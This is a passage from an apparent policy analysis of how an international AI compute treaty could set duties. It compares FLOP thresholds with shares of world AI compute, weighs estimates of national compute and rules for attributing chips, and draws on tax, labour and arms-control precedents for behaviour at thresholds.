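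Whether this rules out a relative line depends on what the duties are for. If they are meant to find out what new models can do, a relative line is about right, because unfamiliar capabilities mostly appear first at the frontier. Two years after a model appears there, inspectors should know what models of that strength can do, and governments have had some time to prepare. If the duties are meant to keep a known danger out of the wrong hands, a relative line stops covering models just as more developers become able to make them.

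A relative line also lets one developer affect other states' duties. If a company in state A trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the line would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, and state B, whose largest run is 2 × 10^26, would lose its duties without changing anything. If the leaders stopped scaling, the line would stay the same while others caught up, and the number of models above it would grow much as it does with a fixed line.

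The treaty body would also have to know the size of the largest run, which is the number companies are least willing to publish. Transformer reports that some people thought xAI might have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, while other estimates were closer to 10^26. If the line were one tenth of the largest run, it could be anywhere from about 10^25 FLOP, the line in the EU AI Act, to 10^26, the line in the revoked US executive order. A secret military run would be worse, since the line would be too low for every state and nobody outside the state that trained the model would know.

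## Measurements of national AI compute

Total-share counting requires knowing a state's AI compute and the world's, but not the size of any training run. Nobody measures either total directly, so researchers estimate them from sales reports, customs records and news about data centres. Their estimates agree fairly well for the United States, which has roughly three quarters of the world's AI compute, and much less well for any other country.

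### The world total

Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI compute by adding up the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold. These companies often don't publish exact sales, so Epoch relies on financial reports and industry analysts' work. It doesn't count chips from other makers, which probably matters more for China than for the United States.

Published estimates of global AI compute differ. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* quotes 17.1 million for early 2026, from Stanford University's AI Index, and Epoch AI's later figure for the end of 2025 is 20 million. The three are probably successive editions of the same data. A state with one million H100-equivalents would have 6.7%, 5.8% or 5% of the global total, depending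 on the estimate.

The total also goes out of date quickly. It has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, and it grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. At the second rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would grow to 32 million by mid-2026 and about 50 million by the end of the year. The world bought about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and if sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with their trend, the total would reach 53 million.

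Press reports sometimes get the date and unit of compute figures wrong. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (2026) that the world had about 20 million AI chips "today" and would have 200 million by the end of 2028. Their 20 million matches Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025, which is measured in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. If both figures come from the same estimate, growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring the total to about 310 million by the end of 2028.

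### Counting clusters

The most quoted national shares come from Epoch AI's list of clusters of GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. As of May 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the computing performance on this list and China had 15%. Each entry gives the cluster's chips, country, owner and users where Epoch AI could find them, and links to the news articles or company statements it is based on.

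This method misses unannounced clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced the list, gives the shares as percentages of "total performance in our dataset", which is only part of the world's compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

Uneven coverage can distort the shares a lot. If the list included a quarter of China's compute and half of every other country's, the true shares would be 65% for the United States and 26% for China. The shares also depend on which entries are counted. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used only the 482 existing clusters on the list with a confirmed location and performance, and got 77.6% for the United States and 10.8% for China.

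Others often repeat the numbers without these qualifications. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, wrote that the United States "controls about 75% of global frontier AI compute", and NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* presented the 75% as a share of the world's total AI computing capacity.

Including planned clusters causes a much bigger error. The data site Voronoi ranks the United Arab Emirates (UAE) second in the world for 2025, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents, although the whole world had about 20 million. Voronoi attributes this total to around 188,000 chips, so each chip would have to be as fast as 120 H100s. The total probably comes from Epoch AI's list, which includes a campus planned for Abu Dhabi at 20 million H100-equivalents and a phase of the Stargate UAE project at 2.5 million. Epoch AI labels both figures as very rough guesses.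 The Stargate phase is part of the same campus, so adding the two figures counts some chips twice. A treaty body that copied this ranking would give the UAE heavier duties than China because of chips that are only planned.

### Following chips through customs

Epoch AI published a better source for national shares in October 2026. It uses customs records to track AI chips imported into each country, then adds the chips that the country makes for itself. The shares quoted earlier, 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 for the United States and about 10% for China, come from this source. They are based on where chips end up, so a chip that Microsoft installs in Malaysia should count for Malaysia.

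Customs records also have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with smuggling. An analyst would count most of those servers in Malaysia if they relied on Malaysia's records, but in China if they relied on China's. If neither country had recorded the shipments, the analyst would have no reason to count any of the servers in China.

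*Chart of the Week*, from the investment newsletter publisher Banyan Hill, puts the American share of new compute at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, citing Epoch AI. A Hindi-language explainer from the Indian news site ABP Live also attributes the 78% to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's own summary gives only the total share since 2022, so the yearly shares are second-hand, but they fit that total. The average of 62% for the stock at the start of 2025, 72% for the 13 million H100-equivalents sold that year and 78% for another 12 million in early 2026, weighted by amount of compute, is 72%.

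If the yearly shares are right, a treaty that counted only new chips would give the United States a higher score than one that counted the whole stock.

Banyan Hill also reports, again second-hand, that China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number. Combined with China's 10% share of compute, this would mean that the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Counting chips is easier than rating them, but a treaty that used chip counts would nearly double China's measured share.

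### Who owns the chips

A third way to measure national shares is by who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates each company's holdings from chip vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates and reports of large purchases. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Another American company, xAI, owned about 3%. Together the six owned about 74%, and the full American share is higher because it also includes smaller cloud companies.

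According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share has fallen over time. This figure leaves out smuggled chips and any chips that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds, which are attributed to the cloud companies. Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria. Some data centres belong to joint ventures or to companies set up for a single project, and a treaty would need a rule for dividing their compute.

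The three methods give an American share of between 72% and about 75%, but a Chinese share of 5%, 10% or 15%. An error of three percentage points would be about 4% of the American share but more than half of the lowest Chinese estimate.

### How much compute does China have?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that China could have obtained by any route. Its total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million:

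- **Legal imports** come to about 460,000 H100-equivalents. This is the most certain part, because the sellers are public companies.
- **Smuggled chips** come to about 450,000, of which 140,000 arrived in 2024 and 312,000 in 2025. The interval for 2024 alone runs from 17,500 chips to 780,000.
- **Domestic chips and compute rented abroad** make up the remainder, roughly 1.9 million.

A companion article estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and reached nearly the same total. ChinaTalk takes the agreement as a sign that the estimate is roughly right, but claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. Two estimates this uncertain could also agree by chance.

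Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of around two million H100-equivalents. If the estimate of 1.3 million that were not smuggled is right, the total would range from 1.6 million to 2.9 million across the smuggling interval.

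Tao (2025) reports in *China's AI compute centers* that China declared 788 exaFLOPS of AI capacity in June 2025, or 7.88 × 10^20 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. The market research company IDC projected 1,037 exaFLOPS by the end of that year. At 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, the projection equals about one million H100-equivalents.

| What the figure counts | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
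| China's declared capacity, projected to the end of 2025 | About 1 million | 5% |
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones (Epoch AI) | Just over 1 million | Just over 5% |
| Total implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | 2 million (1.6 to 2.9 million) | 10% (8% to 15%) |
| Chips in China and compute rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | 14% (9% to 24%) |

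Estimates of China's share of total AI compute range from 5% to 24%. If a treaty divided a $100 million budget by share of compute, China would pay between $5 million and $24 million. If heavier duties began at 10%, China would face them under the highest estimate but not under the lowest.

Much of this spread comes from what people choose to count. The Institute for Progress estimates that 24% of China's compute will be remote access to data centres abroad by the end of 2026, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). Taking 24% off ChinaTalk's total leaves 2.1 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of the world's, which is close to the total that Epoch AI's estimate implies. This is only a rough check, because the dates don't match exactly. A treaty could define whether rented and smuggled chips count, but applying that definition would still require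 knowing how many there are, and the people who know have good reasons not to disclose it.

Smuggled chips also affect other states' scores. The world total already includes these chips because their makers sold them, so finding 660,000 in China would lower other countries' combined share by about three percentage points. The United States' score would barely change, but a transit country could lose most of its score.

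The choice of unit could raise or lower China's share of AI compute. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide 73% of the world's capacity on Epoch AI's index of capacity for running AI agents, compared with 50% of its peak computing speed. China can't buy these chips legally, so its share would probably be lower on that index. But China bought about 1.5 million H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip with unusually good memory. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running finished models. Rating each H20 as equal to one H100 would add nearly 1.3 million H100-equivalents to China's total. States would therefore have a reason to argue about the unit as well as the count.

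China's share of world AI compute, counting only chips on its own soil, may well keep falling. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. Rented compute is a growing part of China's total, and the Institute for Progress expects it to reach 31% by the end of 2027.

### Whose chip is it?

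An attribution rule can assign a chip to the state where it is located, the state of its owner or user, or the state where the model's developer has its headquarters. The choice makes no difference for most American chips. For example, according to Epoch AI's cluster list, Oracle will pass its cluster in Abilene, Texas, to Microsoft, which will rent it to OpenAI. The site and all three companies are American.

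Other cases involve companies, sites or funding from more than one country. NDTV, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses 36,000 advanced GPUs in Malaysia through a cloud partner. Alibaba Cloud runs six data centres in Malaysia, according to iG. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as both owner and user of the planned second phase of Stargate UAE, and the French developer Mistral as the user of a planned campus in France that will draw on French and Emirati money.

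| Case | Where the chips stand | Owner | User | Developer's home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's rented GPUs | Malaysia | The cloud partner's state | China | China |
| Alibaba Cloud's data centres | Malaysia | Probably China | Its customers' states | Depends on the model |
| Stargate UAE, second phase | UAE | United States | United States | United States |
| Campus for Mistral | France | Possibly split with the UAE | France | France |

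If ByteDance's GPUs are Nvidia B200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, they amount to 90,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.3% of the world's stock in mid-2026. Reassigning them would change China's total only slightly but probably change Malaysia's a lot. The same rule would decide which state is responsible for a frontier run. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over three days, and the run would count for Malaysia by location and for China by developer.

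Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, mentions accusations that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. A treaty body that attributed training runs to the country where they took place would have to ask Thailand about a run that the developer's own government denies.

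The Institute for Progress estimates that about three quarters of the foreign data centres China uses are in Southeast Asia. Applying that share to ChinaTalk's total gives roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. This rented compute would count towards Malaysia and its neighbours under a location rule, but towards China under a user rule.

"User" can also mean the person who asks an AI model a question. Mint's *The great compute buildout* puts India at 3% of the world's data-centre capacity but around 10% of ChatGPT's users. If 44% of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents answered questions, as in the estimates cited earlier, and Indians asked a tenth of those questions, then about 75,000 H100-equivalents were answering questions from people in India. This is about twice the roughly 38,000 GPUs that Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* says the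 government has secured through its IndiaAI Mission. Few treaty drafters would want to count those H100-equivalents as India's, but a treaty that assigns compute to its "user" would need to define the word to rule that out.

The United States has been changing its attribution rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explained in May that American regulators could restrict remote access by placing conditions on chip exports, but had not done so. They also had few ways to restrict remote access at data centres in the United States, because sales to companies operating there are not exports, even if the buyer has a foreign parent. Export law mostly depended on where a chip went and who bought it.

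In November the US government announced that data centres in other countries will need a licence to supply significant amounts of AI compute to firms with Chinese owners or headquarters. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* notes that Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States, so whether they can rent a chip without a licence would depend on where it is located.

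Counting compute by location is probably the easiest rule to enforce, because inspectors can visit a building and the host state has authority over it. Ownership is easier to disguise. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres throughout Southeast Asia, and American officials wanted to stop companies like it from supplying China. An ownership rule would count those chips as Singapore's unless inspectors could show that someone else controlled them.

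A user rule comes closest to measuring who gains the capability, but it depends on information that companies keep private. According to the Institute for Progress, cloud providers rarely reveal who their customers are or how much capacity each uses. Epoch AI estimates compute by user, but its *AI Chip Users Documentation* covers the leading developers, not countries. The drawback of a location rule is that a state such as Malaysia would take on duties for work that foreign companies do on its soil. It could pass some of those duties on to the companies through licence conditions, or refuse to host them.

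### Ten states under both measures

Counting models has attribution problems too. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* assigns a model to the countries of its authors' institutions, so a model with authors at a British and a Canadian institution adds one to each country's count. Poleg would add half to each. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of large models and their estimated training compute, records the country of the organisation that developed each model. None of these rules depends on where the training chips were.

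The table below assigns models to the developer's country and compute to the country where the chips are located. The model counts are minimums based on Epoch AI's estimates for individual models. The six American models counted are GPT-4, Grok-3, Grok 4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but there are certainly more. An entry of "No reliable figure" doesn't mean the value is zero.

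| State | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 6 | 72% of compute supplied since 2022 |
| China | No reliable figure, probably several | About 10% (5% to 24% across definitions and estimates) |
| Saudi Arabia | 1, uncertain | No reliable figure |
| France | No reliable figure | No reliable figure; under 5% for the whole EU |
| Germany | No reliable figure | No reliable figure; under 5% for the whole EU |
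| UAE | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |
| Malaysia | No reliable figure | No reliable figure; perhaps 1% to 2% |
| Japan | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |
| South Korea | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |
| India | No reliable figure | 0.2% to 1.6% |

The United States comes first on both measures. China comes second in compute, and almost certainly in number of models too, because Poleg finds that the two countries account for nearly all the training compute of notable models. With two million H100-equivalents, China would need about three and a half hours at 40% utilisation to perform 10^25 FLOP, so it would be very surprising if it had trained no models at that scale.

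Below these two, the rankings differ. Saudi Arabia ranks high on models because of Saudi Aramco's Metabrain, which is only just above the threshold by an estimate that Epoch AI rates as low-precision. If that estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the probability that Metabrain is above the threshold is about 53%. Most of the country's compute is still to come, since the large Saudi sites on the cluster list have planned dates between 2028 and 2031.

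By contrast, Malaysia would have a substantial score under total-share counting by location but little or none under frontier-threshold counting by developer. Chips in Southeast Asia that serve China make up roughly 2.5% of world compute, and Malaysia may hold much of that share because it has benefited most from the region's data-centre boom. The 1% to 2% in the table is a guess on that basis. But many of the companies using those chips are foreign, so their models would count for their home countries.

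The UAE could follow the same pattern if the Abu Dhabi campus goes ahead with American companies as its main users. Its share of world compute would probably be smaller than the plans suggest. If world compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the 2.5 million H100-equivalents in Stargate UAE's second phase would be under 1% of the total at the end of 2028. Even the full 20 million planned for 2030 would be less than 3% of the total at the start of that year.

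France might rank higher by models than by compute, because it has its own developer, Mistral. The planned campus would add about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2028, less than half a percent of the world's stock by the end of that year. Japan and Germany were leaders in traditional supercomputing, but Epoch AI describes their role and France's among AI clusters as marginal. A treaty based on an older ranking of supercomputers would therefore overstate all three countries' AI compute.

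Estimates of India's share of world compute vary widely, which shows how thin the evidence is for most states. ABP Live puts the share at 1.6%, but the origin of that figure is unclear. The IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 GPUs would be about 0.2% of the total at the end of 2025 if all of them were H100s, though this figure leaves out private data centres. With fast enough links between them, 38,000 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about eight days. India could therefore move within two weeks from a low rank on both measures to a high rank on the count of frontier training runs, without buying more chips.

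According to Epoch AI's customs data, states other than the United States and China together have about 18% of the compute supplied since 2022. Most of their individual shares are therefore small, and an error of one percentage point could move a state past several others in a ranking. Existing evidence is enough for a treaty to divide duties between the two largest states. Ranking the others would require chip declarations from each of them and a way to check those declarations.

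## How states and firms behave at thresholds

A cliff effect matters in practice only if it changes behaviour. Economists have looked for such changes in tax and labour law, where they can count thousands of people or companies on both sides of a threshold. The treaty record has far fewer cases and no control groups, but it covers states rather than people or companies.

### What a jump in cost does

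In economics, a notch is a point where total cost jumps. In taxation, a notch arises when a small change in behaviour causes a sudden change in the total tax someone owes, as Slemrod (2013) explains in *Buenas notches*. At a kink, only the rate on additional income changes, so one more rupee of income adds a little extra tax on that rupee and none on the rest.

Pakistan's income tax had notches because each bracket applied one rate to a person's whole income. For a self-employed person, one rupee above 500,000 added 12,500 rupees of tax. Suppose that the rate went from 10% to 12.5% at that point. Someone with exactly 500,000 rupees kept 450,000, while someone with 505,000 kept about 441,900. The second person earned more and ended up with less. This remains true up to an income of about 514,300, because the width of the losing range is

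jump in tax / (1 − new rate) = 12,500 / 0.875 ≈ 14,300.

Nobody who understands the rule and can adjust their income should be in that range. People somewhat above it may also lower their income, because the extra income after tax isn't worth the extra work.

The same reasoning applies to a training run. A developer whose run is just above a threshold gains by shrinking it to the threshold whenever the duties cost more than the extra compute is worth, net of its own cost. That net value is often small, because a developer who chose the run's size sensibly stopped where the next FLOP was worth just what it cost, so the last part of the run brings in hardly more than it costs.

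A simple model gives an idea of the amounts. Assume that each doubling of training compute is worth the same to the developer, which fits the way models improve with scale, and that compute has a constant price p per FLOP. If the developer would choose a run r times the size of the line T in the absence of any duties, cutting it to the line costs

p × T × (r × ln r − r + 1).

At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, the compute for a run at a line of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million (p × T). Cutting a planned run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to the line would cost the developer only about $130,000, net of the rent saved. The table gives the largest planned run that a developer would shrink to the line at each of three invented levels of duty.

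| Cost of the duties | Line at 10^25 FLOP | Line at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| $10 million | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

The model probably overstates the effect for frontier companies, which can gain a lot from being slightly better than a rival. It also assumes that the developer bears the duties. Under a treaty the state would bear them, and a company would have no reason to shrink a run to spare its government those duties unless the government passed the burden on. If heavier duties began at 1% of world compute, a state at 0.99% would likewise have a reason to delay buying more chips.

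### Taxpayers just below the line

*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem 2012, published in final form in 2013) examines how Pakistani taxpayers responded to notches in the income tax schedule. A later version, a chapter of Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, covers every personal income tax return filed for 2006 to 2009, about four million in all. The schedule for the self-employed had 13 notches, and the tax rate rose from zero to 25% across them.

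Measuring bunching requires knowing how many people would have been just below the line if the line did not exist. Kleven and Waseem sorted taxpayers into income bands of 500 rupees, fitted a smooth curve to the bands well away from each notch, and used the curve to predict the number of people near the notch. They focused on the four notches from 300,000 to 600,000 rupees that were far enough apart to study separately.

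Far more people than the curve predicted reported incomes just below each of these lines. The excess was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number predicted for one band. Fewer people than predicted reported incomes above the line, and this shortfall extended 35,000 to 40,000 rupees past it, so the most responsive taxpayers had lowered their reported income by around 10%.

Even so, most people in the losing range stayed there. Between 51% and 86% of the self-employed people whom the curve predicted in that range were still in it, although they could have kept more money by reporting less income. The share was about 90% among wage earners. Some people had misunderstood the tax. Around 15% to 30% of those in the losing ranges had miscalculated their own tax, compared with 5% to 10% of those just below the lines. The share of people in the losing ranges fell from year to year. Waseem estimates that bunching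 would have been two to seven times as large without such frictions.

Governments and AI companies would probably respond more to a threshold than these taxpayers did. A developer plans a large training run as a single decision that costs millions of dollars, and it employs lawyers who know where the threshold is.

In 2008 Pakistan replaced the tax notches for wage earners with a schedule that let them choose a gradual increase. The bunching at the old thresholds disappeared, and the new kinks produced no statistically significant bunching. This is good evidence that the jump in tax had caused the bunching, since the taxpayers and their jobs had stayed much the same.

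Bunching can also occur when a threshold is set as a share. Pakistan taxed people as self-employed, at higher rates, if at least half of their income came from self-employment. Kleven and Waseem found more people than expected just under 50% and fewer just over it, which they interpret as people shifting income from one category to the other. Measuring compute by share therefore doesn't prevent bunching if the duties still jump at a particular share.

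### French firms with 49 employees

French companies that reach 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with staff. Dismissing ten or more workers at once also becomes more expensive.

*Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used this threshold to estimate what the duties cost. It used tax data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year, and based its main results on roughly 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms normally falls along a smooth curve as size increases. In France the curve had a bulge from about 46 to 49 employees, a dip just above, and then a lower level for all larger firms.

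Garicano and colleagues fitted an economic model to these three features. The bulge and the dip come from firms that stay small to avoid the duties, and the lower level comes from firms that accept the duties and hire fewer people as a result. They estimated that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. The loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP if wages can't fall much, as in France, and 1.3% if they can fall freely. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) also starts from the cluster at 49, and treats the duties as a one-off cost on first reaching 50 employees plus a continuing payroll tax.

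Some or all of the cluster at 49 employees may come from companies under-reporting their workforce. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, point out that the tax data contain the number of employees a company declares. They recalculated each company's size from payroll records, using the same definition, and the spike at 49 disappeared. Payroll records are much harder to falsify, because employers' social security contributions are based on them and errors bring heavy fines.

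The proportion of companies that declared fewer employees than they had rose from about 50% to 70% at the 50-employee threshold. Companies with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out one, companies with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which brought the declared total to 49. Honest mistakes are unlikely to produce this pattern. Under-reporting also helped companies avoid works councils. The proportion of companies with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared size passed 49, probably because unions and staff could look up the declared size but could not easily find out the legal one. The working paper *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* presents this evidence in more detail.

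The two teams disagree about how much real growth the line prevented. Garicano and colleagues found the jump at 50 in payroll headcounts as well, though less clearly, and they say their cost estimate depends mainly on the lower level of the curve for larger firms. Askenazy and colleagues reply that such estimates assume companies above the line obey the law, when many don't. But both teams agree that declared numbers cluster just below a line where duties begin, which matters more for a treaty than their dispute. If a treaty body received only declarations, it couldn't tell a state that had limited its training runs from one that had only claimed to.

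### Cruisers under the Washington Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes close to a natural experiment on the two measures because it limited different kinds of warship in different ways. For capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers, it capped both the tonnage of each ship and the national total. According to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and each navy's replacement tonnage had its own ceiling. Other surface warships were limited only per ship, to 10,000 tons and guns of at most 8 inches.

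| Navy | Capital ships, total tons | Ratio | Carriers, total tons | Cruisers, total tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 | No limit |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 | No limit |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 | No limit |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 | No limit |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 | No limit |

The negotiators had tried to set totals for the smaller ships too. According to the blog Naval Gazing (2018), they dropped the idea because the dispute over it grew so heated, and they took the limit per ship from Britain's Hawkins class, whose ships were unusually large for the time. Most other recent British cruisers displaced only 4,000 to 5,000 tons.

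The upper limit soon became the standard design. Over the next decade and a half the five navies built nearly 60 "treaty cruisers" with guns of about 8 inches, most of them at or close to 10,000 tons. When the London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on cruiser totals, it allowed the United States 18 ships of this type and 180,000 tons, or exactly 10,000 tons each. Britain's allowance averaged about 9,800 tons and Japan's about 9,000.

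The limit per ship was not the only cause. The treaty had largely stopped battleship building for a decade, which shifted emphasis to large cruisers, according to Pen and Sword Books' description of *Warships After Washington*. Navies planning for a war across the Pacific would also have wanted big ships anyway. But neither reason explains why so many designs stopped at the same number.

Britain suffered most from the result. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, Britain needed 70 cruisers to police its empire but couldn't afford that many at the new standard size. It therefore tried to lower the limit per ship at a conference in Geneva in 1927, which failed because the United States wanted large cruisers. It tried again in London in 1930.

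Lower thresholds had similar effects. The Washington treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only above 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a carrier, the *Ryūjō*, of about 8,000 tons. The London treaty removed that exemption but did not limit warships of up to 600 tons. Japan then designed torpedo boats to fit under 600 tons but armed them so heavily that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934.

Counting runs above a fixed line resembles the cruiser rule. It gives states a reason to limit the size of each run, but not the number of runs below the line. The analogy isn't perfect, because the cruiser rule prohibited ships above 10,000 tons, while a state could cross a treaty's FLOP line if it accepted the duties.

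The totals led to a different kind of dispute. A fixed ratio ranks countries publicly and stays the same even as the countries change. Japan wanted 70% of the American capital-ship tonnage but got 60%, which many in its navy saw as both an insult and a military handicap. In 1930 it again got 60% for large cruisers, but 70% for small ones. At the end of 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

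### Ozone duties and consumption per head

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its Article 5 let a developing country delay its obligations by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per head a year of the main controlled substances. Richer countries ended nearly all use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1996, and Article 5 countries did so by 2010.

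Because the limit was per head, countries with very large total consumption could qualify for the later deadline. At 0.3 kilograms each, China's 1.1 billion people could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, close to a third of world consumption in 1986. China and India both stayed out of the treaty at first, so the later deadline alone was evidently not enough to bring them in. They joined in the early 1990s, after the other members agreed to set up a fund to pay for the change to safer chemicals.

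A country could qualify by getting below the threshold at any time before 1999, which gave those just above it a reason to cut. A few small and fairly rich developing countries started above it, and the members later reclassified several of them. This fits the idea that the threshold encouraged cuts, but it is weak evidence because these countries were also cutting under the treaty's other rules.

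The delay also affected behaviour in ways that the line itself didn't. Consumption in developing countries, especially China, kept rising into the mid-1990s. The treaty then froze each Article 5 country's consumption at its average for 1995 to 1997, so a country that used more in those years could use more afterwards. Economic growth alone could explain the increase, but a compute treaty that based allowances on a future year would give states the same reason to build quickly. While CFCs were still legal to make in some countries and banned in others, smugglers brought large amounts into the United States.

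A state that has gained lighter duties is unlikely to give them up, even when the formula that granted them is out of date. The Montreal Protocol sorted countries into two groups by CFC consumption per head, which long ago stopped indicating a country's wealth or its contribution to the problem. South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates still have Article 5 status. When the members added new chemicals to the treaty in 2016, they kept the old groups and split the Article 5 countries into two, so that India, Pakistan and several Gulf states could start later than China.

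### Paying the United Nations by share

The United Nations divides its regular budget among its members using a scale that the General Assembly revises every three years. A member's rate starts from its share of world income, with reductions for foreign debt and low income per head. No member pays less than 0.001% or more than 22% of the budget.

No state seems to have shrunk its economy to save on UN dues. The dues are tiny compared with national income, and across most of the scale a little more income raises them only a little. The scale has also kept up with change far better than the naval ratios did, and states didn't have to renegotiate the principle behind it. China's rate rose from about 1% in 2000 to 20% for 2025 to 2027, while Japan's fell from about 20% to 7%.

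Disputes over the UN's scale of contributions have been about the maximum and minimum shares and the discounts for poorer countries. The maximum was 25% until 2000, when the United States, the largest contributor, used non-payment to get it lowered. Congress had made payment of overdue contributions conditional on a cut, and the other members eventually agreed to 22%, with the media owner Ted Turner giving about $34 million to cover the gap in the first year. The discounts also create a small jump in what a country owes. Its discount shrinks gradually as its income per head approaches the world average, but once it passes the average, it must also help pay for other countries' discounts.

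A ceiling would have much stranger effects if contributions were based on compute, which is far more concentrated than income. If a compute treaty capped the United States, which has 72% of the compute, at 22% of the budget, states with the other 28% of the compute would have to pay the remaining 78%. China, with 10% of the compute, would owe nearly 28% of the budget, so it would be capped too. All other states together, with 18% of the compute, would then pay 56% of the budget, about three times their share of the compute.

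### A share as a condition for starting

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 used shares of emissions to decide when each treaty took effect. Kyoto needed 55 members, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Paris needed 55 members that together produced 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

Kyoto met its condition on the number of states in 2002, but the condition on their share of emissions was harder to meet. The United States, which had 36% of the 1990 emissions, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. The other states had 64%, including Russia's 17%, so the treaty could not reach the required 55% without Russia. This gave Russia an unintended veto, which it used to its advantage. In 2001 the other parties almost doubled the credit that Russia could claim for its managed forests.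 In 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified Kyoto later that year. The protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

The Paris Agreement took less than a year to enter into force. Emissions were spread across more countries, so no single state could block it. China and the United States joined at the same time in September 2016, and governments hurried to finish before the American election that November.

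The emissions shares used for the Paris Agreement came from each state's latest report to the UN. China's latest inventory dated from 2005 and put it at about 20% of the world total, well below its real share by 2015. Few people objected, because the number affected only the date the agreement took effect. If the same list had set each country's payments, China would have saved a great deal by using a ten-year-old inventory.

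For AI compute, a 55% condition would in effect require the United States to join, because all other states together have only 28%. The United States would also meet the condition alone. Any share condition above 28% would give it a veto, while one of 28% or below would let the treaty start without it.

### Do training runs bunch below 10^25 or 10^26?

No published study appears to have tested whether training runs cluster below either threshold, and the public data are not good enough to test this reliably.

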